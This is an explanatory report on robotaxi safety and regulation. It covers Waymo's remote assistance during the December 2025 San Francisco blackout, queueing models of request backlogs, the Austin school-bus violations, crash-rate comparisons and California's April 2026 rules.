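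Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force, despite reports that the forum had adopted it. The United Nations (2026) notified participating countries of the draft on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. The regulation therefore can't take effect before the end of January 2027.

The UN texts use the term "mitigated risk condition". According to proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the requirements specify when a car must reach this condition but not how it gets there or where it ends up. Examples in the guidance include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot. In an April paper, SAE argued for a clearer aim. Its wording, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), would have a system that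 leaves its operational design domain try to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules, whether or not it has a human fallback user. This is close to Smith's minimum, but weaker because the system only has to try to stop safely.

Regulators may not find out how often cars miss that aim. According to another SAE paper from April, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers would not have to report a car that reached the required condition but stopped in an unsafe place. The draft also didn't define an unsafe place, so a car that stopped in the middle of an intersection could count as a success. GlobalAutoRegs lists at least two rounds of amendments in the next phase of the UN's work, which would give countries a chance to close that gap.

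## Asking a person for help, and the San Francisco blackout

A car that can't determine whether to cross a dark intersection can wait at the line and send a request to a remote assistant. The assistant usually answers within seconds, but in a power cut hundreds of cars may send requests at once to a small number of assistants. This is largely what went wrong for Waymo in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Its cars already had the right rule for dark signals, but some waited for a person to confirm it.

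### From the car's request to the answer

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies to ask how they use remote assistance. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its specialists add human judgment in situations such as an unusual road closure. The truck acts on a specialist's suggestion only if it finds a safe way to do so. Most of the other companies describe a similar arrangement.

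Waymo's reply to Markey gives the most detail about this process. The car sends a request when a situation is ambiguous, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed. Software then assigns the request to an available agent certified for that type of question. Nobody at Waymo watches a particular car in case it gets into trouble.

The agent needs to know what is around the car and what the car plans to do. At Motional, another robotaxi developer, the car sends its proposed plan with the request, and the agent can use the car's exterior cameras and sensors but not those in the cabin.

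When a car sends a confirmation request at a dark signal, the agent verifies that it is safe and appropriate to go. If a lane is blocked, the agent can suggest a path around the obstacle. Motional's agents can approve the car's plan or propose another, such as two lane changes to get past a congested pick-up area. Some of the work has little to do with driving, such as checking whether a car is clean.

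The car then checks the answer against what its sensors detect, and it can reject the suggestion or delay acting on it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car waited to take a suggested path because a cyclist was about to ride through it. Once the road cleared, it backed up to make room and merged.

Sending the data takes up very little of the total time. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. The whole exchange, including the time the agent spends looking and answering, takes seconds on average.

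The car keeps working on the problem while it waits for an agent. Waymo told Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent answers. But in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi passenger services in the state, Waymo (2026) says that cars with a confirmation request at a dark intersection wait until an agent deals with it, so they stay where they are if the agents fall behind.

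Waymo says that if a car loses its connection, it can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. Aurora's rule is broader. A truck that gets no answer for any reason makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. The difference matters in a blackout, because a car whose request is at the back of a long queue may get no answer even if its connection works.

### Where advice ends and remote driving begins

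Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it does have a tool for a car that has stopped on a fast road next to the shoulder. An agent can prompt the car to move forward at 2 miles an hour, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

Tesla goes further by letting its operators take direct control as a last resort. They can do so only if the car is moving at no more than 2 miles an hour, and can then drive it at up to 10. At 10 miles an hour, a car would clear a 25-metre intersection in about six seconds, which could be very useful in a blackout. But the operator has to stay with one car throughout, and delays matter more under direct control. With Waymo's overseas delay in each direction, a car at that speed would travel about 2.2 metres between a change in the scene and the car's response to the operator.

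Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles, thinks that companies make too much of the distinction between remote assistance and remote driving. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he says that all robotaxis have remote drivers and that the important question is whether the car and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. The label "remote driver" is debatable, since an agent who answers "yes, the signal is dark" isn't driving in any ordinary sense. But his question is useful for understanding the blackout, because a capable car with a capable agent can still block a street if the car has to wait ten minutes for an answer.

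### How many people are on duty

Waymo was the only one of the seven companies to give Senator Markey a headcount. It had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, roughly half in Arizona and Michigan and half in two cities in the Philippines. May Mobility said only that its team was relatively small, and Tesla said only that it had two centres, in Austin and Palo Alto. Markey's office (2026) criticised the industry for "a stunning lack of transparency" about its use of these workers.

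Waymo told Markey that its ratio of agents to cars was confidential, but it also disclosed that it had about 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 for each of the 70 agents. The number on the road per agent is lower because some cars are parked or charging at any time, but the 70 agents include a specialist team that handles collisions and other emergencies. Entrepreneur reports that the fleet had grown to nearly 4,000 by August, and Waymo doesn't seem to have published a newer number of agents.

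One agent for 43 cars can be enough on a normal day. If each request takes 30 seconds, the agent can keep up as long as each car asks for help no more than about once every 22 minutes. But during a blackout, a car might reach a dark signal every few minutes.

### 20 December 2025 by the clock

A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The times below come from Waymo's filing and from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which SFMTA submitted for itself and the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

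| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 noon | Some traffic signals are already dark. Waymo reports no notable problems for the first few hours. |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters arrive at the substation, find a Waymo blocking traffic and have to move it. |
| About 3 pm | Waymo begins recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power. City dispatchers start calling its emergency hotline. |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above normal, and answers slow down. |
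| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out for Natoma Street and 7th Street. A disabled Waymo stops it on the way. |
| 5:28 pm | City staff call the hotline to have that car moved. |
| 5:32 pm | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue. A Waymo blocks one of the units. |
| 5:53 pm | A dispatcher is still on hold about the Waymo on Grant Avenue. |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service. City staff call again about the ambulance. |
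| 6–8 pm | Reports of incidents involving driverless cars reach their peak. |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The city's filing doesn't describe what this meant for the patient.

Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline between about 3 and 8 pm and spent two hours and 36 minutes on them, mostly on hold. One person stayed on the line for 53 minutes. The dispatchers had little time to spare, because the city's 911 operators received 3,978 calls that day, compared with an average of 2,785. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted the company himself.

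At a city hearing in March, Waymo's Sam Cooper took full responsibility for the "communication gaps", according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*. The size of the blackout can't fully explain those gaps. In an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the same hotline without an effective response, until the mayor sent a text message, according to SFMTA.

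The car at the substation doesn't fully fit Waymo's account either. Firefighters found it more than two hours before the surge in requests, so the backlog that began at about 5 pm can't have caused it to stop. It could have stopped for an ordinary reason.

Suspending the service didn't clear the streets at once, because cars without passengers still had to drive through dark intersections to reach a parking place or a depot. The city identified 42 incidents between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and the largest number came in the two hours after the suspension. In seven of the incidents, Waymos blocked public transport, and one public transport vehicle was 41 minutes late. The true totals are probably higher, because city staff were too busy to record everything.

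Fire crews that find a stopped car in their way may first try to direct it with hand signals. If that fails, they try to talk to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the company can't reposition the car, it may release control so a firefighter can move it. City records show that emergency crews moved cars in at least four incidents that day, while Waymo knew of two.

### 1,593 stops, 829 cars

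Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They had 1,593 stoppages there, each lasting at least 120 seconds, in which the car couldn't proceed without outside help.

This number counts stops, but some accounts treat it as a number of cars. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis stalled" in its summary of the March hearing, which is nearly twice as many cars as Waymo had in the area. Cars averaged just under two stops each, though some may have had none and others several. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, correctly reports nearly 1,600 stoppages.

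Waymo says that the total includes stops caused by heavy traffic, erratic drivers and routine situations such as a congested merge, as well as stops at dark signals, but it doesn't break the total down. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so even if every logged stop had been at one, there would have been about 23 long stops for every 100 crossings.

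More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, so the cars were rarely stranded for good, but the stops may still have been long. Even if each had lasted only the two-minute minimum, they would add up to 53 hours of stopped time. Waymo declined to tell the March hearing how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

The other stops ended in manual retrieval. If the 96% figure is exact, there were at most 63 of them. SFCTA reports at least 63 retrievals. CBS News describes the 63 as cars that had stopped in intersections to wait for human commands, but Waymo's count of retrievals includes cars parked out of the way of traffic.

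### Did the cars lose their connection?

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic signals. CBS News says the cars lost contact with their base when 5G service failed. Drive Tesla's *Waymo's Robotaxi Fleet Shuts Down and Traffic Chaos Ensues* says it was more likely that a Waymo data centre had lost power. Waymo told the site that the cause was the scale of the outage and its effect on traffic signals.

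A complete loss of service doesn't fit the evidence. A car without a connection can't send a request, so the agents would have seen fewer requests, but they saw a surge. If the cars behaved as Waymo describes, those that lost contact would also have looked for somewhere to pull over instead of waiting at the intersection.

Patchy service is harder to rule out. Mobile masts often have batteries that last for a few hours, so coverage could have got worse late in the afternoon, just as the cars began to have trouble. In its account to the CPUC, Waymo attributes the slow answers to the volume of requests and doesn't discuss mobile coverage. The sun also set just before 5 pm, and unlit streets may have made the cars less certain, although Waymo doesn't suggest this. The cars' connection records would show how much each factor mattered.

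Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without mobile service and blamed regulators for requiring a 5G connection. But that requirement doesn't stop a car from pulling over when it loses its connection.

Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith suggested two other possible causes. The cars might have rejected everything the agents recommended, or the company might have managed its requests badly. Waymo's account of a backlog fits the second much better. The company hasn't published how often its cars rejected advice that evening, so rejections could still have added to the delays.

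### What Tesla's and Zoox's cars did

Elon Musk wrote that Tesla's robotaxis "were unaffected" by the outage. Smart Cities Dive points out that Tesla's San Francisco cars had human drivers on board. Tesla's lawyer, Casey Blaine, confirmed this at a California Public Utilities Commission hearing on 9 January (*Reporter's Transcript*, 2026). She said the cars were Level 2, with a safety driver in the driver's seat, and that rides continued without interruption.

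Thubron reports in *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team* that Tesla later used the blackout to argue that its service was more reliable than Waymo's. The comparison is poor because at Level 2 the human driver is responsible for crossing a dark intersection, so Tesla's uninterrupted rides aren't evidence that its software could have managed alone.

Zoox would be a better comparison because it was running a small, invitation-only autonomous service in the city. At the same hearing, its lawyer said the company hadn't had enough time to prepare an answer and asked to reply in writing. It remains unclear whether Zoox's cars stopped or whether any had staff on board that evening.

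### How a queue of cars builds up

Remote assistance can fall behind quickly. Suppose 800 cars are driving in a blackout, each reaches a dark signal every five minutes while moving, and the helpers can clear 40 requests a minute.

With all 800 cars moving, they reach 160 dark signals a minute. If half of these encounters prompt a request, the helpers receive 80 requests a minute and can clear only half of them. The queue grows, but not forever, because a waiting car doesn't reach any new signals. It settles when the cars still moving send exactly 40 requests a minute:

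moving cars = (40 × 5) / 0.5 = 400

The other 400 cars are waiting. At 40 requests a minute, each waits about 10 minutes. If the queue started empty, about 250 cars would be waiting after 10 minutes and about 380 after 30 minutes.

| Share of encounters that prompt a request | Cars waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | No lasting queue | Very short |
| 30% | 133 | 3.3 minutes |
| 50% | 400 | 10 minutes |
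| 100% | 600 | 15 minutes |

If a tenth of the encounters prompt a request, the helpers receive 16 a minute and have plenty of time to spare. The system works well until the share reaches 25%. Just above that, cars begin to pile up, even though each car's behaviour has changed only slightly.

The size of the fleet has the same effect. With 80 cars instead of 800, even a 50% request rate produces only eight requests a minute. Waymo's lawyer told the CPUC that the company had chosen to let its cars request confirmation freely early in its service, and that this had worked in smaller outages. In the example, the same policy would work until the fleet reached 400 cars.

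Extra cars above that number only add obstructions. With 800 cars on the road, 400 are stuck. The company could withdraw half its fleet and provide almost as much service, because nearly all of the remaining 400 would be moving. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its helpers are and makes fewer cars available when necessary.

Cars in the example meet dark signals more often than they did on the real evening. The 800 cars would reach 9,600 dark signals in the first hour if none had to wait, while Waymo's cars crossed about 7,000 in the whole day. Waymo hasn't published its request rate or how fast its agents worked, so we can use the example to see how a backlog can form, but not to reproduce the one on 20 December.

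### Triage, and cars that block one another

Smith warns that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can make delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. This could happen, for instance, when requests wait too long. An answer that comes after ten minutes may no longer suit the scene, and the car then has to ask again. If that happened to a quarter of the answers in the example, the helpers would resolve only 30 encounters a minute. About 500 cars would then be waiting, for nearly 17 minutes each.

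Triage means answering the most urgent requests first. It can greatly reduce the harm, although it doesn't shorten the average wait, because the helpers still clear 40 requests a minute. A car blocking an ambulance could get an answer in seconds while a car on an empty side street waited a little longer. But the system has to know which car is blocking the ambulance, and on 20 December that information came from dispatchers who were on hold.

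Smith was also struck by pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Suppose five are in line at a dark signal and each has asked for help. If the fifth car gets its answer first, it still can't move, and the answer may be out of date by the time the four ahead of it have gone. He suggests the company may need to free particular cars first, which is difficult if its system treats each car separately.

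The cars could also share the agents' answers. Once an agent has confirmed that a signal is dark, the next car to arrive doesn't need to send the same request. If 200 signals are dark and each confirmation remains valid for ten minutes, the agents receive at most 20 of these requests a minute, however many cars are on the road. Each car would still have to judge for itself when it was its turn to go.

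### What Waymo changed

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had made two changes aimed at this problem. It now gets an internal alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. It can also mark an area as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests.

The alert is useful but late, because it depends on the surge it is meant to control. On 20 December it would probably have come about 5 pm, less than an hour before Waymo suspended its service anyway. In the example, more than half of the eventual queue forms within ten minutes, so staff would have to react quickly.

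Marking the area helps more, because Waymo could have done it soon after noon, when it already knew that some signals were dark. As in the earlier camera example, a car with information about a regional outage can be fairly sure that a signal is dark, so it has little need to ask a person for help.

The marked area has to stay up to date as the power returns. Suppose half the signals have power again before anyone removes the mark. With the same camera figures, if a car with a clear view detects no light, the signal still has only about a 0.1% chance of working. In low sun, the chance rises to about 5%, which is high enough to justify a confirmation request.

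Waymo told the CPUC that it wanted its cars to be more decisive at dark signals while remaining safe. Joseph Augusto, an Uber and Lyft driver and union member, said at the same hearing that he had been stuck behind a Waymo that froze in the road on 20 December. He also described two near-crashes with Waymos that he said had run red lights. His account is only an anecdote, but it suggests that fewer checks could replace blocked streets with a more dangerous mistake.

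The most useful figure for judging this would be how often agents told a car not to cross. If they approved nearly every request, the checks were adding delay and very little safety, but removing the checks would be risky if agents stopped one car in 50. Markey asked how often human input changes a car's plan, and Waymo withheld the answer as confidential.

The company also told the March hearing that it had further trained its hotline staff and created a triage-type system for operational problems. It wouldn't say when it would have more staff to speed up its responses. California's 2026 rules also cover response times for emergency crews.

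Only the scale of the blackout was new to Waymo's fleet, although the company called it a novel challenge. Fortune (2025) quotes Shane Gusman, director of Teamsters California, as saying that blackouts, wildfires, floods and earthquakes are "all too common" in the state. His union has an interest in limiting driverless vehicles, but the city's emergency planners make the same point.

### The gridlock of 4 July 2026

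On the Fourth of July, six and a half months after the blackout, Waymos blocked streets in San Francisco again, this time with the traffic signals working. The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) reports that dozens of the cars stalled in traffic after the fireworks show. More than 30 got stuck in the show's only parking area and blocked it for hours, according to KQED.

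Some of the cars ran out of battery power. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* adds that tow trucks couldn't get through the traffic, so some removals took three to four hours. Shuttle buses were stuck in the same jam. The city had planned for the event and set up a geofence, a digital boundary, to manage traffic, but it didn't prevent the gridlock.

Neither of Waymo's main fixes for the blackout applies here. There was no power cut to mark on the map, and an alert for requests about dark signals would not go off when the signals are working. Even a very large team of agents could have given only limited help. An agent can suggest a path around an obstacle, but not when people and cars fill every path, and no agent can recharge a battery remotely.

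A driverless car that stops and waits for help can run out of power, because it still has to run its computers, sensors and air conditioning. If these used 3 kilowatts, a car with 9 kilowatt-hours left would be flat in three hours. It would then need a tow truck, which would have to get through a jam that the car was making worse. Manual retrieval is therefore least dependable when many cars need it at once.

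Some of the other changes could have helped. With triage, Waymo would know which stalled car to move first, and better hotline staffing would let the city report stalled cars sooner. Neither Waymo nor the city seems to have published a count of stops for that night, so it isn't clear how much these changes achieved. Waymo had not commented to CBS News when the story appeared.

Unlike the blackout, the fireworks had a date and place that the company knew in advance. It could have limited the number of cars near the waterfront, sent only well-charged ones and moved them out before the show ended. These decisions concern the whole fleet, and a car stuck in the parking area could not have made them.

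## Testing and regulating for events nobody listed

After the blackout, Waymo changed how its cars handle dark signals, and after the freeway incidents it changed how they recognise work zones. Such changes prepare a fleet for the kinds of event it has already handled badly. Before a company puts more cars on the road, it also needs some idea of how many kinds of event its cars have never encountered and how well they would handle them.

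### Why miles say little about rare events

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Those miles provide plenty of evidence about everyday events, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, but very little about events that happen once a decade.

If an event never happens in n miles, its true rate is below about 3/n per mile, with 95% confidence. If a fleet drove 271.3 million miles without a fatal crash, its fatal crash rate would be below about 1.1 per 100 million miles with the same confidence, which is close to the American average for human drivers. Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven far enough for a statistical comparison of fatal crashes.

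The 3/n rule also assumes that the miles are independent, which they aren't in an emergency. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals during the San Francisco blackout, but they ran the same software on the same day, and the same agents answered their requests. Those crossings are therefore closer to one observation of how a fleet handles a blackout than to 7,000.

### Estimating how many kinds of event are still unseen

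Nobody can count the types of event that are missing from a company's log, but the log contains a clue. If many types appear in it only once, there are probably others that haven't appeared at all. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, turns this into a number:

P(next event is of a new type) ≈ N₁ / N

Here N is the number of events in the log and N₁ is the number of types that appear exactly once. Suppose a company has logged 10,000 unusual events, and 300 types appear only once. The chance that the next unusual event is of a new type is then about 300/10,000, or 3%. If the fleet meets 3,000 unusual events in the next week, it will meet about 90 new types, or slightly fewer because some would turn up twice.

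This works because any event that is the only one of its type in the log would have been new to the company if it had come last. Exactly 300 of the 10,000 events are the only ones of their type, and if the events come in no particular order, each of the 10,000 was equally likely to come last.

The estimate depends on how finely engineers sort the events. They could treat "officer directing traffic" as one type with hundreds of sightings, or split it into dozens of types, including "officer hidden by cross traffic", which has a single sighting. Finer sorting produces more single sightings and a higher estimate. The estimate also ignores harm, so a sofa in the road and an earthquake each count as one type. Engineers should count each emergency once, however many cars log it. If 800 cars log the same blackout and each log is counted, blackouts will look very familiar even though the company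 has been through only one.

Moving to a new city breaks the estimate, because it assumes that the next event comes from the same mix as the log. Suppose a fifth of the unusual events in the new city belong to types that don't occur in the old ones. The 3% still applies to the rest, so the chance that the first unusual event is new becomes:

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.03 ≈ 22%

Waymo notes that the cities in its crash data have no appreciable snowfall, so neither its own record nor the human one it uses for comparison covers driving in snow. The mix of driving conditions can also change in a city the company knows well, for example after an earthquake.

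### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's main evidence of safety is a comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. The table gives its figures up to June 2026.

| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers | Crashes avoided, by Waymo's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 82% | 357 |
| Any reported injury | 82% | 841 |

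Waymo counts its crashes from the reports it has to file with NHTSA, whoever was at fault. For human drivers, it uses police reports and state mileage figures from the same counties, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It adjusts the human injury rate for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. The other two rows have no such adjustment, which probably makes them a little unfair to Waymo. Researchers can download the data and repeat the calculation. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) published an earlier comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, in a peer-reviewed journal.

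A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, broadly agrees. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) adds that there were 81% fewer injury crashes, and that the overall reduction in crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's cars crashed slightly more often than people did, though the sample was small.

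The institute's study covers about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). It therefore ends before the school-bus violations, the blackout and the start of public freeway rides. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) analysed more recent federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was still falling. It also reports that California had just banned the cars from its freeways.

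Both can be true, partly because Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets. It also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, because police data doesn't count untouched vehicles either. In October 2025, an SUV steering around a stopped Waymo on US 101 hit a pickup truck. A similar crash on a city street would apparently not count against Waymo.

### Safer on average, worse in an emergency

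A car can also have an excellent average and still be worse than a human driver in unusual conditions, because those conditions make up so little of its driving. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 miles are ordinary and one is unusual. The rates in this table are illustrative.

| | Injury crashes per million miles, driverless car | Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary miles | 0.6 | 4 |
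| Unusual miles | 40 | 8 |
| All miles | 0.64 | 4.0 |

The car is five times as dangerous as a human driver on the unusual miles, but its overall rate is 84% lower, so passengers would be much safer in it over a year. A regulator deciding whether it should drive during a power cut would need the middle row, which can't be seen from the overall rate.

Many of the failures never appear in crash statistics. Waymo reported no collisions in its school-bus recall or in its November recall over closed freeway lanes. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Austin had recorded 230 problems with self-driving cars since 2023, including blocked traffic and ignored police directions, but only two collisions in 2024. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a shooting in which three people died. An officer drove the car into a parking garage within 90 seconds, and emergency officials said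 the delay made no significant difference.

Waymo argues that its crash rate could not be so low if its cars failed in many of the challenging situations that people meet over a lifetime of driving. Its examples are a pedestrian who suddenly appears from behind a vehicle and another driver who runs a red light, and it says both happen regularly at its scale. The argument is convincing for events that common, but much weaker for a citywide blackout, which is so rare that the cars could handle it badly without noticeably changing the average crash rate.

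### What each kind of test can show

A scenario library is a collection of known situations that engineers run against every new version of the software to check that it still handles what the old one did. Engineers add to the library after each incident, but they can't cover every combination of conditions. Twenty separate conditions, such as rain, a dark signal and a hidden officer, give 190 possible pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

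Developers can run many of these cheaply in simulation, without endangering anyone. Waymo, for instance, reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about the ordinary causes of fatal crashes, such as speeding. The result depends on how realistically the simulated vehicles move, and it covers only crashes that had already happened.

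On a closed track, engineers can use real cones, glare and unlit traffic signals, so they can find sensor problems that would not show up in a simulator. But track tests are slow. At ten minutes each, 3,000 runs would take 500 hours. The other drivers are also usually staff who know what is about to happen.

Engineers can also test a car by removing something it relies on. They can cover the signal heads on a test track, delete the lanes from the car's map, disconnect the car from remote assistance or blank out the signal lights in recordings of real drives. They don't have to predict why a signal would go dark, because the car faces much the same problem after a substation fire as after an earthquake.

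The most useful test for events that nobody listed is to remove things the car depends on from recorded drives, because there are fairly few of them and the number of possible events is endless. If there are 12, including the map, each type of sensor and the phone connection, engineers can remove each one in turn and then each of the 66 pairs. They would still miss events that add something to the scene, such as a fire hose across the lane. The other vehicles in a recording also can't respond when the car does something new.

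Any of these tests would have missed the main problem in the blackout if it used one car at a time. A single Waymo on a track could have stopped at a dark signal, asked for confirmation, received it within seconds and crossed correctly. An emergency exercise tests the company as well as the car. In a tabletop exercise, staff from the company and the city talk through an imagined disaster. This can expose a missing phone number or an unclear chain of command. The company would have to send its agents simulated requests at the rate a whole fleet would produce, while city dispatchers called its hotline, to find out how long the queue of requests gets.

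A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. It can't be stronger than the tests behind it. Waymo breaks down the possible hazards, sets an acceptance criterion for each and checks the evidence before it deploys the software. A good safety case also states its assumptions, such as that agents answer within seconds, so that a reviewer can ask what happens when they don't.

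### The school buses in Austin

When a test or an incident reveals a fault, engineers fix it, but it is harder to tell whether the fix also prevents related faults. Waymo's trouble with school buses is an example.

The cars moved off too soon near stopped school buses because of a feature meant to keep them from holding up priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's recall report, a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' behaviour, and the system then classified some cars waiting for a school bus as being in its way. The first known case was on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and every affected car had new software by 17 November. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault.

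A week after the update, the federal regulator, NHTSA, emailed Waymo about 19 violations documented by the Austin school district and asked whether the company had stopped driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district wanted (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused to stop driving at those times, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its recent fixes sufficient.

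Then, on 12 January 2026, another Waymo passed a school bus in Austin, for a different reason. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped correctly and sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

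The November update could not have prevented this, because it changed how the car weighed a bus's progress against its own duty to wait. The second failure came from a wrong answer and from how much the car relied on it. Suppose the car's cameras gave an 80% probability that the signals were active, and agents answer such questions wrongly one time in 20. After a "No", the probability is:

P(active | "No") = (0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

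That is far too high for a car to drive past children who may be crossing. Requiring the car to stay stopped until it detects for itself that the stop arm has folded would prevent both failures, but it could leave the car waiting behind a bus with a broken arm.

When The Texas Tribune published its article in March, the district's police said they had issued 25 tickets since August. Travis Pickford, their assistant chief, said that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, while "the Waymos were not learning". The comparison is a little unfair, because the fleet drives far more than any one person and meets far more buses. But the cars share software, so it is reasonable to expect one car's ticket to change how the others behave.

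The violations did become less frequent. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* gives a total of 24 by mid-January, only five more than in the November email. Waymo also collected data on the district's buses in December, and later said that it had received no citations since March 2026. At the earlier winter rate of roughly six tickets in three and a half months, it would have received about eight over the school weeks between March and early November, so receiving none is unlikely to be luck.

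NHTSA is less satisfied. It opened an inquiry into the update on 9 November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The agency says most of the violations came after the update, but the Austin totals suggest the opposite, so it is presumably counting incidents outside Austin or ones that never led to a ticket.

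The most likely explanation is that the update fixed one cause of the violation and left others. A company can check for this before it announces a fix by withholding some related scenes from the engineers who write it, then testing the new software on them. For the school buses, these could include a bus half hidden by a truck, one facing the car at dusk and one about which the agent gives a wrong answer. If the software handles only the scenes the engineers worked from, the fix is too narrow.

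### California's rules of April 2026

The California DMV adopted new regulations on 28 April 2026. Some took effect immediately, and the department is phasing in others. Three of the new rules directly address problems from the blackout.

Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. In December, one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on Waymo's hotline. Companies also need staff who can move a car once the call is answered.

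The second rule gives companies two minutes to direct their cars to leave or avoid an emergency area. During the blackout, the city sent companies "avoid the area" messages about a fire near Grant Avenue at 5:32 and 5:37 pm, according to SFMTA. At 5:53 a dispatcher was still on hold about the Waymo blocking the street. The new rule might not have cleared the street, because a company could meet the limit by sending the instruction to a car that can't move. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the department changed the rule's wording, after comments from interested parties, to match a state law that requires companies to "issue direction" to their fleets.

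Third, companies must report immobilised vehicles. The department expanded its definition of manual intervention to include a person driving the car away. If the reports cover only stops that end in manual intervention, they would have left out most of the stops during the blackout, because the car drove on by itself after more than 96% of them. The department also dropped its requirement to report every time a test driver switched off the automated system, because it found that those reports gave little useful information about safety.

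The rules also require a safety case. Covington, a law firm, notes that the safety case must address at least 14 areas and that the department will evaluate its substance, with outside experts if necessary. The department rejected companies' objection that the requirement was too broad. Companies must describe how the evidence supports their safety case, but they don't have to submit all the evidence. They must also show that their cars don't pose an "unreasonable risk", which the regulations don't define.

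The manufacturer of an ordinary driverless car must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before commercial service. The average American takes about seven years to drive 100,000 miles, and many people go longer than that without encountering a citywide blackout. Testing over that distance can reveal that a car handles everyday traffic badly, but it can't reveal much about how the car handles rare events.

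The department's power to act afterwards may matter more. The department can limit a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or the weather in which its cars operate. In November it banned Waymo from freeways after the repeated closed-lane incidents. Since 1 July, police have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond. Covington reports that the California Teamsters have promised to challenge the regulations in court and some state and federal politicians want to overturn them.

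### Emergency plans that grow with the fleet

San Francisco's transportation agency, SFMTA, had proposed broader requirements in a filing to the CPUC on 13 February 2026. Every company would have to write an emergency plan suited to the size of its driverless fleet, consult local agencies on it and update it as the fleet or service area expands. Cities could ask a company to test the plan in tabletop exercises and on the road. They could also obtain data on the number, length and location of its cars' stoppages, which Waymo treats as confidential.

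Tying the plan to fleet size makes sense, because a remote assistance queue that works well with 80 cars can fail with 800. The city wants the plans to be mandatory because it has found companies most cooperative when a permit decision is pending. The DMV's April rules require companies to update their plans for dealing with first responders every year. Covington points out that the rules leave the CPUC's separate requirements for robotaxis unchanged, so San Francisco's request remains a matter for the CPUC.

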